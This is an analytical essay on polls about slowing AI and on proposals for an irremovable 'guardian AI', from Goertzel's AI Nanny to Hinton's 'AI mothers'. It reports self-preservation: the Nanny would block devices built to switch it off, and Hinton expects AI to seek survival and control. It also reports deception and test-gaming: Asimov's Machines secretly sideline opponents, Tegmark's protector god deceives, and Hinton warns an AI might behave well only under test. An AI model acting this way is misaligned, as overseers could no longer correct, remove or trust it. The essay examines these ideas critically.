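The wish for slower development is steadier than most opinions on AI. AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. The Los Angeles Times reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% too slow. In March, before that month's warnings from AI company staff, 66% told Ipsos that AI development needed to slow down, according to Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026).

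Much of the polling on particular remedies comes from organisations that want more regulation. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose 2023 open letter called for a pause in AI development. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, reports its own poll in *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025).

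In September 2026, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had just announced. The bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Common Dreams reports that 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

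| Poll | What people supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Demand Progress, 2025 | Companies should prove AI systems are safe before releasing them | 79% |
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | "Slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI" | Nearly three-quarters |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | A bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 68% |
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | "Immediate pause" on development "until safety is proven" | Just under two-thirds |
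| Demand Progress, 2025 | More government oversight "even if it means slower AI progress" | 57% |
| Public First, September 2026 | A pause, when the alternative is to continue for AI's benefits | 48% |
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | Superhuman AI should never be developed | 30% |

A one-sided description of a proposal can raise support for it, because most people have never heard of the proposal and have little else to go on. Suppose a pollster says that a bill would stop companies from building machines that humans cannot control, but doesn't mention that it might delay new medicines or help China catch up. Opposing the bill then sounds like wanting uncontrollable machines. A pollster who mentioned only the delayed medicines might find a majority against the same bill. Common Dreams paraphrases the Data for Progress question, so its article does not show how evenly the poll presented the Sanders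 bill.

Arguments do not always change support much. In 2023, YouGov tested three wordings of a question about a six-month pause, and support varied by only four points. The answer options may matter more. Only 48% of Americans chose a pause in the Politico poll, where the other option was to continue for the sake of AI's benefits. In the Demand Progress poll, support was 22 points lower for the measure that came with a drawback, though the two questions were also about different measures.

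The Bryson Gillette survey was fairly balanced in some respects. Its descriptions of advanced AI mentioned both supporters and critics, and respondents rated possible benefits as well as risks. But its description of superhuman AI included the claim that many researchers expect it to follow expert-level AI quickly, perhaps within weeks, and left out that others disagree. Respondents could also support several approaches at once, so high support for one does not mean they rejected the others. Among those who worked in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, yet heavily regulated development was the group's most popular option, so some must have supported both.

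Support for a permanent ban is probably much lower than the 68% support for the Sanders bill. In a Bryson Gillette poll, only 30% said superhuman AI should never be developed. The share rises to 64% when it includes people who said developers should first confirm they can control it and make it safe. That total is close to support for the bill, so many of the bill's supporters may want proof of safety more than a permanent ban. The bill also combined a pause with a ban, so respondents could not say they supported only one of them.

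Jacob Coxon's resignation is very unlikely to explain the 68%, since Data for Progress published its results the day after he resigned. The bill had the support of 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans, even though conservatives are much less likely than liberals to fear that AI will end humanity. Some Republicans may have other reasons for wanting to restrain AI companies.

Bryson Gillette also found that people who knew more about AI's current abilities were more cautious. Of those who scored high on its quiz, 71% opposed developing expert-level AI under current conditions, compared with 45% of those who scored low. But the quiz gave points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. Someone who assumes the worst about AI would get those questions right without knowing much, which could account for part of the difference.

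### Whom do people trust to decide?

Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. The most popular answers were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. Technology companies came fourth overall, but they were the first choice of people with low scores on the quiz. For guidance on safety, people trusted university researchers most. One in five trusted nobody, rising to 30% among those very concerned about AI's long-term effects.

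Few Americans trust AI companies to put safety first. In a later Demand Progress poll of 2,257 likely voters, 8% of Democrats, 9% of independents and 18% of Republicans trusted them to "adequately prioritize safety" (ScheerPost's *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks on AI* (2025)). Opinion was less negative in the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey, where a third of respondents thought developers had the public's interests and safety in mind and 42% thought they did not. The samples and questions differ, though, and a person can believe that a company means well but doubt that it will accept lower profits for safety.

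Voters who distrust technology companies do not always support government regulation of AI. In a 2023 poll that Public Citizen cites, 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves, but only 56% would support a federal agency to regulate AI, so at least a quarter must have distrusted the executives without supporting the agency.

In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). But 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI, and few thought either main party had an advantage on the issue.

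International scientific organisations may do well in such polls partly because none of them has the power to decide how companies develop AI. Respondents were therefore judging an idea, whereas they could judge companies and governments by what they had done.

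## Who has proposed a guardian AI, and what would it do?

Supporters of a guardian AI argue that as weapons and the tools for making them get cheaper and easier to use, fewer people are needed to cause a disaster. No government can watch everyone, and rival governments often fail to agree even on precautions that would benefit them all. An AI that could monitor the whole world, act within seconds and favour no country might stop a catastrophe that human institutions would miss. Some supporters dislike the idea of living under such an AI but fear that the alternatives will be worse.

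Ben Goertzel proposed a temporary AI guardian in 2011. Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier imagined a far more powerful one. Since 2025, Geoffrey Hinton has argued that AI should look after people as a mother looks after her baby.

### Could an invention destroy civilisation?

Nick Bostrom makes the most general version of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial technologies) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful ones). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one by luck rather than care, and that it has no way to uninvent a technology.

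Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If it had needed only household materials, secrecy would eventually have failed, because other scientists would have made the same discovery. A government could have banned glass, but pieces would have remained everywhere. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. In a world of about eight billion, that would be more than 8,000 people.

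The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. Many people also act out of self-interest, and a few want destruction. Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population or cutting world economic output by more than half for over a decade. Humanity could recover from such an event, so the hypothesis covers more than existential risk.

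Stopping the individuals would require very intensive policing. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who may question the wearer or send a drone. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's economic output. Stopping the states would require a global authority that could overrule them. Bostrom argues that they would not stop voluntarily, citing the Cold War, when both superpowers knew that an accident could annihilate them but agreed to only limited disarmament.

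This argument supports surveillance and global governance, but not by itself a guardian AI, because in the Panopticon people still decide what to do about a suspect. A supporter of a guardian must also argue that a machine would use these powers better than people would, perhaps because it would never take a bribe or spy on a political rival. Even then, the argument justifies only a narrow guardian. Bostrom says it favours the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and to settle the most dangerous disputes between states. It doesn't justify having an AI run the economy or look after people's health.

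Bostrom leaves the hypothesis open but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He does not judge whether the case it makes for such powers outweighs their dangers, which include despots whom nobody could overthrow. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. Humanity's survival so far does not settle the matter, because it is what one would expect whether civilization-destroying technologies are impossible or just not yet invented.

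### One decision-maker for the world

A guardian with worldwide power would be what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a singleton. In this kind of world order, a single agency makes decisions at the highest level, and it can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its territory, such as taxation. A friendly superintelligence could be a singleton, but so could a democratic world republic or a dictatorship.

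Any singleton can solve coordination problems. Suppose two countries would both prefer a world without swarms of killer drones, but each builds them because it fears the other will. Neither can safely stop first. A singleton could forbid both from building the drones and check that they obeyed, which would also save them the cost of the arms race.

The obvious danger is a bad singleton. When a single state adopts a ruinous system, some of its people emigrate, its competitors overtake it, and its reformers can learn from more successful countries. A world under one authority lacks these checks because there are no other countries. Bostrom adds that advanced surveillance could make a singleton permanent by letting it stop every internal challenge.

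He nevertheless thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He pointed to the growth of human organisation from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international bodies. If he is right, people cannot avoid a singleton and should try to get a good one, which strengthens the case for a guardian. But the trend has sometimes reversed. The United Nations has grown from 51 members at its founding in 1945 to 193 now, largely because empires broke up.

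A singleton could also arise without anybody choosing it. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, Bess (2020) argues that people should not build superintelligent machines, but he also asks what would happen if they did, including whether one machine would come to dominate the world and whether it would be benevolent.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The most detailed design for a guardian is the AI Nanny, which *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes as a sketch of a general class of systems. Goertzel wants it to delay the Singularity, the point at which superintelligent AI would transform the world faster than people could follow, until people have worked out how to make the Singularity go well.

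Goertzel describes the Nanny's intelligence as "somewhat above the human level", but then suggests a much larger gap, in which it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes. His proposal needs the larger gap because the Nanny has to recognise and stop any attempt to build something more intelligent than itself. He compares the Nanny to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps.

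It would be connected to powerful surveillance systems, both online and in the physical world. It would also control a huge number of robots and have access to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems in homes and other buildings. Its designers would give it an explicit set of goals, and it would choose whichever actions it calculated would best achieve them. The goals include the following:

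- It has a strong inhibition against changing its built-in goals or rapidly changing its own intelligence.
- It must stop anyone from developing technology that could keep it from achieving its other goals.
- It must help to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of things people commonly need, such as food, housing and computers.
- It has a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance.
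- It must stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it may be misinterpreting its goals.
- It must hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

The limits on how the Nanny can change itself stop it from starting the Singularity it is there to prevent. Without them, it could do so by repeatedly rewriting its own program, using each gain in intelligence to make the next. Goertzel accepts that these limits will make the Nanny less capable than it could be.

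Under the rule about majorities, the Nanny has to predict what people would oppose, without holding a vote. A plan that 55% of humanity disliked might still go ahead, since that is not a strong majority. The duty to block threatening technologies could also cover more than advanced AI. For example, the Nanny would have a reason to stop people from building a device to switch it off, because the device would threaten its ability to carry out its goals.

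Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny watches over children while they grow up and then leaves. But his Nanny would hand power to another AI rather than back to the people it had been minding. They are supposed to have learned to design that AI safely by then. If they succeeded after 20 years, he would still have them wait the other 180, although a duty to hand over "within" 200 years seems to allow an earlier date. If they had not succeeded after 200 years, they could launch the Nanny again.

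A term with no limit on renewals might never end. Goertzel (2012), in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity until it's better understood?*, explicitly includes a version that would prevent the Singularity permanently. Later writers have changed other parts of the design. *First human upload as AI Nanny*, for example, suggests that the nanny be a copy of a human mind running on a computer, on the grounds that it would be less alien than an artificial mind and so less dangerous.

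### Is the Nanny the lesser evil?

Goertzel says he hates bosses and bureaucracies, and he agrees with critics who call his proposed Nanny odious. He also finds government odious but considers it necessary, because without it armed gangs would take over. People could do without government in the Stone Age, when they had few dangerous tools. They now have many more, and he expects that they will eventually need a Nanny for the same reason.

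His argument has five premises. Nobody can realistically halt technological progress. Progress allows individuals and small groups to do more damage with less skill and money. People will become less and less able to monitor what others are developing. A Nanny would be significantly easier to build than a superintelligence that would reliably bring about a good Singularity. A permanent or very long ban on new technology would be undesirable. The last premise is a value judgement, and he considers the others likely but not certain.

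Goertzel also considers alternatives to a guardian AI. The inventor Ray Kurzweil suggested giving up only the most dangerous lines of research, but Goertzel thinks regulators are too slow to enforce such a policy. Others wanted to stop much more research. Goertzel replies that if the United States stopped developing AI, China and Russia would see an opportunity rather than follow its example.

His plans for installing the Nanny weaken this last reply. He says it would take either unprecedented cooperation among the most powerful governments or a single group that imposed the Nanny on everyone else without asking. Yet governments that trusted one another enough to give a machine control of the world could probably also agree not to build dangerous AI. Goertzel could answer that they would have to agree on the Nanny only once, while a treaty can collapse whenever a member changes its mind.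 That is a real advantage, but it also means that nobody could reverse the decision if the Nanny turned out badly. Goertzel's whole response is "Oops" when he imagines someone finding a fatal flaw in the plan just after the launch.

The premise that a Nanny would be easier to build is the weakest. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that making one safe would mean solving most of the problems of making a superintelligence safe. Later developments have also weakened Goertzel's own reasoning. He expected advanced AI to come from systems with explicitly written goals, which he thought developers could turn into a Nanny without much trouble. He expected more difficulty with systems modelled closely on the brain, if their designers poorly understood how they worked. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks that learn from examples. They are not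 copies of the brain, but their developers have a similarly poor understanding of how they work.

### A superintelligence that governs for good

Yudkowsky's idea was more ambitious. As Goertzel describes it, the safest course for humanity would be to first build a Friendly AI, meaning one whose goals are reliably good for humans. It would be dramatically more intelligent than people and would keep the same goals however often it improved itself. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky described one form this might take, the Sysop, named after the system operator who looks after a computer network. The Sysop would act as a kind of operating system for the physical world. It would let people do as they liked except harm others against their will, just as a well-designed computer does not let one user delete another's files.

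Muehlhauser and Bostrom gave a more general argument in *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014). Humans steer the future because they are the most intelligent beings on Earth, and they will not always be. Once machines overtake them, what happens will depend mainly on the machines' goals, so people need to get those goals right beforehand. This argument is about which AI should end up in charge, and it assumes that some AI probably will. Someone who thinks humans could stay in control of very intelligent machines need not accept it.

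A Friendly superintelligence would have no obvious reason to step down. If its goals were good, stepping down would again expose people to every danger it had been holding back. It could also do far more for them than the Nanny, which has to limit its own intelligence. But if its makers had got the goals slightly wrong, it would have no successor to correct the mistake. A temporary guardian is safer in this respect only if it steps down on time.

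The plan also requires someone to decide what counts as good for humanity. Yudkowsky later proposed coherent extrapolated volition, under which an AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. Goertzel admired the aim but objected that nobody had any idea how to build such a system. Yudkowsky now warns that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, so he no longer recommends trying to build one.

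### Tegmark's dictator, gatekeeper and god

Guardians could differ greatly in what they did and whether people noticed. The physicist Max Tegmark explored the possibilities in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), which sets out 12 scenarios for a world with advanced AI. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarises them for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. Three of them involve a guardian:

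- The benevolent dictator runs society and enforces strict rules. Everybody knows this, and most people think it is a good thing.
- The gatekeeper interferes only as much as it must to prevent anyone from creating another superintelligence.
- The protector god is almost all-knowing and all-powerful. It tries to make people as happy as possible, but intervenes only in ways that leave them feeling in control, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists.

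Suppose a company starts training a new superintelligence while one country prepares to invade another. The gatekeeper would shut down the company's project and ignore the invasion, unless the invasion made a rival AI more likely. The benevolent dictator would openly stop both. The protector god might cause a fall in the markets that leaves the company without funding, and send the invading general a convincing but false report about his enemy's strength, and people would put both down to chance.

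The gatekeeper leaves people the most freedom to run their own affairs, but Conn notes that technological progress would be "forever stymied", because the one thing people could never build is a superintelligence of their own. If a superintelligence could have cured every disease, the gatekeeper would be responsible for the people who went on dying. Goertzel's Nanny is also meant to block advanced AI, but in its original form it would fight disease too and eventually make way for a successor.

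Tegmark includes a human equivalent of the gatekeeper called "1984", after George Orwell's novel, in which a surveillance state bans certain kinds of AI research. In his zookeeper scenario, an all-powerful AI keeps some humans alive, but they feel like animals in a zoo. The zookeeper and the benevolent dictator might have exactly the same power, and these short descriptions distinguish them mainly by how people feel about the result. A guardian could presumably turn one scenario into the other by changing people's feelings instead of their circumstances. The protector god raises a related worry about freedom, because people could feel in control without being in control.

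### Hinton's AI mothers

Hinton, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, presented his version at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. Rogelberg (2025), in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'*, reports his reasoning. Like Carlsmith, Hinton expects a sufficiently intelligent AI agent to try to stay alive and get more control, whatever its other goals. He argues that people will not be able to dominate a much cleverer machine, so they should build one that cares about them. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said. The only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

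An AI with a maternal instinct might be able to rewrite its own program and remove that instinct. Hinton replies that most AI mothers would not want to, because they would not want people to die. He drew a comparison with human mothers at the Starmus festival in Tenerife on 20 October 2026, according to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre que cuida de su bebé indefenso?* (2026). A mother whose baby cries at night may wish she could sleep, he said, but she would not want to lose the instinct that gets her up, because she knows the baby would suffer.

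Hinton had gone further at an earlier conference in Toronto, where he said that only caring AIs would be able to protect people from rogue ones, according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother*. The AI mothers would therefore have to be powerful enough to defeat other superintelligences, which makes them guardians and not just kinder assistants. According to one of his slides, they should want people to realise their "full but rather limited potential". Unlike the children in Goertzel's comparison, Hinton's babies never grow up, at least compared with their mothers.

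His comparison also exaggerates how much control a baby has. Crying can get a mother out of bed, but she decides whether the baby is vaccinated, and she takes scissors away from it however loudly it screams. A baby influences its mother only because she cares about it. People would have the same sort of influence over Hinton's AI, and could not make it do anything it thought was bad for them.

Hinton presents this as a direction for research. In Toronto he called it "the best I can do here, so far". He has also supported a ban on developing superintelligence, though he thinks more powerful AI is coming anyway because it is so useful. In 2026, according to El HuffPost's *El Nobel que dejó Google avisa*, he said that developers could not build intelligence and assume that kindness would follow, and that they should choose training data as carefully as parents choose what a child reads. IBTimes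 UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) points out that nobody has yet shown how to make a superintelligence reliably put human safety first. Hinton warned at Starmus that AI systems might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. An AI that did not care about people could therefore appear motherly during testing.

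### Replies to Hinton

The best-known reply came from Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and longtime friend of Hinton's. According to TechCentral.ie, she disagreed with how he framed the problem and called for "human-centred AI" that preserves people's dignity and agency. The Current's *AI pioneers are split on the technology's risk to jobs* reports that she and Hinton shared a stage at the next Ai4 conference, in August 2026, where she urged people to understand AI as a tool and asked for "science, not science fiction".

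In her reply, Li describes the relationship she would like people to have with AI. Most people would probably prefer it to being babies, and Hinton might too. He doubts it will be possible once machines are much cleverer than their users. Calling AI a tool does not show that it will remain one. Li's position is much stronger if superintelligence is a long way off or never arrives, since people would then be giving up their independence for nothing.

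Yann LeCun, who expects no catastrophe from AI, said that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of LeCun's own plan. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* quotes his description of "objective-driven AI", which engineers would build so that it could only pursue objectives people gave it, within fixed limits. The two most important limits would be empathy and submission to humans, along with many simpler ones, such as not running people over. LeCun and Hinton agree about empathy, but Hinton thinks submission will fail and wants AI to care for people as a parent would. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that he rejected the idea of keeping machines permanently subservient.

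Other critics object to the idea of a maternal instinct. The philosopher Paul Thagard, cited by TechCentral.ie, argues that human mothers' care depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack. In his view, a machine could at best simulate caring, and might stop when its incentives changed. Dupré writes in *The "Godfather of AI" Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity* that the instinct may be partly a myth even in humans, because many women feel no immediate bond with a newborn and attachment often develops over time.

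Neither objection defeats Hinton's proposal. He needs only an example of reliable care, and adoptive parents provide one without the hormones of pregnancy. A machine that protected people for centuries would have done its job whether or not it felt anything. But Thagard is right that caring behaviour today does not guarantee caring behaviour later, and the variation Dupré describes is a serious problem for Hinton. Some human mothers neglect their children, and relatives or the state can then step in, but if the most powerful AI in the world stopped caring, nobody could step in unless other caring AIs were strong enough.

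### Why is the idea attractive?

Fiction shows the appeal of a guardian better than the technical proposals do. In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four computers called the Machines manage the world economy, and war and hunger have disappeared. The world's leader, Stephen Byerley, notices small errors. A steel company has produced too much, and a canal is behind schedule. He suspects that opponents of the Machines are disobeying them. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin realises that the Machines allow for the disobedience and have arranged the errors themselves, so that these opponents lose their influential jobs. They do this because they must not let humanity come to harm, and they have concluded that harm to themselves would harm humanity.

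Byerley is horrified that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that it never had one, because it was always at the mercy of economic forces and wars it did not understand. Such a ruler is attractive because it knows what it is doing, wants nothing for itself and does not take revenge. It denies its enemies a promotion rather than killing them. But Calvin's answer is only partly convincing, because having no control over events is different from having someone else decide them. A farmer whose crop fails because of the weather has no control over it, but no one has decided that it should fail.

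Life under AI guardians is more enjoyable in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987. The Culture is a galaxy-wide civilisation run by Minds, AIs vastly more intelligent than people. Nobody has to work or needs money, and people live for centuries and change their bodies as they please. The Minds are often funny and seem fond of the humans who live inside their ships. Banks removes most of what people dislike about being governed, since there are almost no laws and the Minds rarely tell anyone what to do. Anyone may leave, and a whole faction does when the Culture goes to war.

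Even so, they do not always ask for consent. In *The Player of Games* (1988), agents of the Culture trick and blackmail a champion game player, Gurgeh, into traveling to a cruel empire. The result is probably good for the empire's subjects, but Gurgeh would still have reason to wonder how many of his other choices had been his own.

These stories are evidence of what people might want from a guardian, but not of whether anyone could build one, since an author can simply decide that the machines are good. In other stories the machines are not good, and readers of Goertzel's article remembered both kinds. One commenter was counting on a Nanny because they thought humanity was doomed without superintelligent AI in charge. Two others were reminded of *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a 1970 film in which an American defence computer joins forces with its Soviet counterpart, called Guardian, and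 takes over the world to prevent war.

### How the proposals compare

Most of these writers say little about how people could withdraw a guardian's power, so the last column of the table is partly inferred from the rest of each design. The High-tech Panopticon shows what changes when humans keep the final decision, though it is not a guardian AI.

| Proposal or story | Power | Duration | Who can revoke it |
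|---|---|---|---|
| High-tech Panopticon | Watches everyone, but human officers decide what to do | As long as governments keep it | The governments that run it |
| AI Nanny, 2011 | Worldwide surveillance and robots; blocks dangerous technology and fights disease and scarcity | Up to 200 years, renewable | Nobody, though it should avoid what a strong majority would oppose |
| AI Nanny, permanent version | Surveillance powers; prevents the Singularity | For ever | Probably nobody |
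| Friendly superintelligence | Almost unlimited | No fixed end | Nobody, unless its goals lead it to step down |
| Gatekeeper | Only what it needs to prevent another superintelligence | For ever | Nobody |
| Benevolent dictator | Runs society openly under strict rules | No fixed end | Nobody |
| Protector god | Almost unlimited, but hidden | No fixed end | Nobody, and many people do not know it exists |
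| Hinton's AI mothers | Enough to defeat rogue AIs; other limits unclear | No fixed end | Nobody, though people can influence them |
| Asimov's Machines | Run the world economy | For ever | Nobody, and they sideline people who try |
| Banks's Minds | Run almost everything, but give few orders | No fixed end | Nobody, though individuals and groups can leave |

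## How many people would let an AI govern?

In several polls, between a quarter and a half of respondents said they would give an AI some of the power that politicians now have. Only about 4% did so when they could instead decide for themselves, with an AI explaining the issues. Hardly any pollsters have asked about an AI that nobody could remove, although most proposed guardians would be irremovable.

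### Polls in Europe

In January 2019, before chatbots became popular, the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Spain polled 2,500 adults in seven European countries, and a quarter preferred AI to politicians for policy decisions. Bischof, in *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?*, describes the AI in one place as making the decisions and in another as guiding them. These are very different roles, because politicians would be free to ignore guidance.

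In 2021 the centre asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about giving some of the seats in their national parliament to an AI with access to their data. Proto Thema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* reports that 51% of Europeans were in favour. Support reached 66% in Spain, 59% in Italy and 56% in Estonia, but 69% of people in the United Kingdom, 56% in the Netherlands and 54% in Germany opposed the idea. Outside Europe, 75% of Chinese respondents supported it and 60% of Americans opposed it.

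The AI in the 2021 poll would have had only some of the seats in parliament, so the human members could have outvoted it. Support for government by AI therefore did not necessarily double between 2019 and 2021. The national figures are also rough. If each country had about 250 respondents, the margin of error was about six points, and opinion in Germany, Estonia and the Netherlands could have been almost evenly split. The British and Chinese majorities are too large to be due to chance, but the question means less in China, where the national parliament has little independent power.

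### Young voters in the United States

Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) describes a poll of 1,496 likely American voters aged 18 to 39, conducted between 31 October and 2 November 2025. Forty-one percent supported taking power away from most human lawmakers and giving an advanced AI authority over most public policy, while 49% were opposed. Thirty-six percent supported letting an AI determine people's rights, including free speech and property, and 56% were opposed. Thirty-five percent supported giving AI control of all the world's largest militaries, and 56% were opposed.

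The wording encouraged people to say yes. In Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025), the question about public policy followed the statement that "many Americans are unhappy with the effectiveness" of officials, agencies and politicians. All three proposals began with "If AI continues to improve", and none of the questions mentioned that an AI might make mistakes or resist correction. The stated purpose of the military proposal was to reduce the number of people who die in wars, but this did not overcome most people's objections, and the proposal had the lowest support of the three.

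The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, sponsored the poll. Donald Kendal, who directs its Emerging Issues Center, called the results stunning and said they showed an "incredibly dangerous trajectory". An organisation that wants to warn about young people's views benefits from a high figure, and these questions were likely to produce one. According to the summary, more than a third would let AI replace the Constitution and the Supreme Court. This exaggerates the result, because the question was about *revising* the Constitution so that an AI could determine rights.

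In another 2025 Heartland poll, which presented AI as a danger, Rasmussen Reports found that 77% of likely voters of all ages would support a law to protect their constitutional rights from it. The 41% who supported AI control of public policy probably include many people who had never considered the idea and had heard only one side of it. Opponents also felt more strongly, with 34% of respondents strongly opposed and only 20% strongly in favor.

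### The Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that collects public views on AI, runs a series of online surveys called the Global Dialogues. In the ninth round, which had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. But when participants were asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them and 8.4% wanted a human to. Almost half (49.7%) wanted an AI to help them understand the issues while they decided.

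These answers are consistent. Someone may think a financial adviser would manage her money better than she does and still want to manage it herself. Even when asked to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8% of participants said it should never set the rules everyone lives under. At least 45% of every demographic group agreed with the explanation that humans should decide because they are the ones affected.

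The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports that 58% agreed that AI could make better decisions than local elected representatives, but that figure is almost certainly the share who trust AI chatbots more than their representatives. The project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* gives 58% for trust, and CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government and Social Media* (2026) quotes the project's report as giving 58% for trust and 37% for better decisions. The 37% agrees with the ninth round and is close to the figure of nearly 38% that Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* gives for the fourth.

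People can trust a chatbot more than a politician without wanting it to govern. Participants trusted family doctors even more than chatbots, but that is little evidence that they want doctors to govern.

The table lists the results by how many people were in favour.

| Poll | Who answered | What the AI would do | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| IE University, 2021 | Europeans in an 11-country survey | Take some of the seats in parliament | 51% |
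| Rasmussen Reports, 2025 | Likely US voters aged 18–39 | Control most public policy | 41% |
| Rasmussen Reports, 2025 | Likely US voters aged 18–39 | Determine people's rights | 36% |
| Rasmussen Reports, 2025 | Likely US voters aged 18–39 | Control the world's largest militaries | 35% |
| Collective Intelligence Project, 2025 | Global Dialogues participants | Override rules or authorities if it calculates a better outcome | 28% |
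| IE University, 2019 | 2,500 adults in seven European countries | Make or guide policy decisions instead of politicians | 25% |
| Collective Intelligence Project, ninth round | 1,103 people in 69 countries | Make community decisions for people | 3.7% |

The project recruits participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and does not claim that they represent the world's population. In the ninth round, 67% were under 35. Participants were also unusually urban and used to digital technology, which may make them more open to AI than other people.

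### Is distrust of politicians the reason?

The people who ran the polls mostly attribute support for AI rule to distrust of politicians. Diego Rubio of IE University suggested this in 2019, his colleague Oscar Jonsson pointed to a decades-long loss of belief in democracy in 2021, and Kendal said many young Americans think their institutions are too broken for an AI to make things worse. The explanation is plausible, but the national results don't fit it well. Americans have distrusted Congress for decades, yet 60% of them opposed giving seats to an AI. Support was highest in China, where surveys usually find high trust in the government, though people there may not feel free to answer honestly.

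Party differences in the Rasmussen poll also fit this explanation poorly. The Heartland Institute's *41% of Young Voters Support Giving Artificial Intelligence Sweeping Government Powers* (2025) reports that 55% of self-identified conservatives under 40 would let an AI control most public policy. Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress at the time, so anger at the people in power should have made liberals more willing than conservatives to hand power to an AI. Young conservatives may dislike the whole political class, or they may be less afraid of AI.

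Distrust can also lead people to want more power for themselves. In the ninth Global Dialogue, 48.7% of respondents said a main barrier to having a say in community decisions was that their view would not change anything. If these people had given up on human government, far more than 3.7% should have chosen an AI to decide for them. Most seem to want their opinions to count. In the same survey, 77.2% said they would be more likely to take part if an AI gave them a personal report explaining what a community decision would mean for their household.

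### Do people think machines are impartial?

Ted Lechterman, a philosopher at IE University, writes in Interaksyon's *Could AI replace politicians?* (2026) that money, power and glory do not easily tempt chatbots. But he adds that chatbots pick up biases from their training data and their programmers' assumptions, and often invent facts.

If belief in impartiality were widespread, people should consider decisions by AI alone to be fair. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, tested this in an online experiment with 572 people. They compared three ways of deciding the European Union's budget: by politicians, by an AI system, or by politicians and AI together. Respondents judged three kinds of legitimacy:

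- Input legitimacy depends on whether citizens have a say.
- Throughput legitimacy depends on how fair and open the process is.
- Output legitimacy depends on whether the results are good.

Politicians deciding alone scored highest on input legitimacy. People rated politicians with AI no differently from politicians without it on the process and the results. They tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. The belief that machines are impartial therefore cannot be very common among people like these respondents, though it may still motivate the minority who would prefer an AI. The experiment predates ChatGPT, and people who now use chatbots daily might answer differently.

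The result also helps to explain why IE University found more support in 2021, when it asked about giving an AI some of the seats in parliament, than in 2019. Starke and Lünich's respondents accepted humans and AI sharing decisions more readily than an AI deciding alone.

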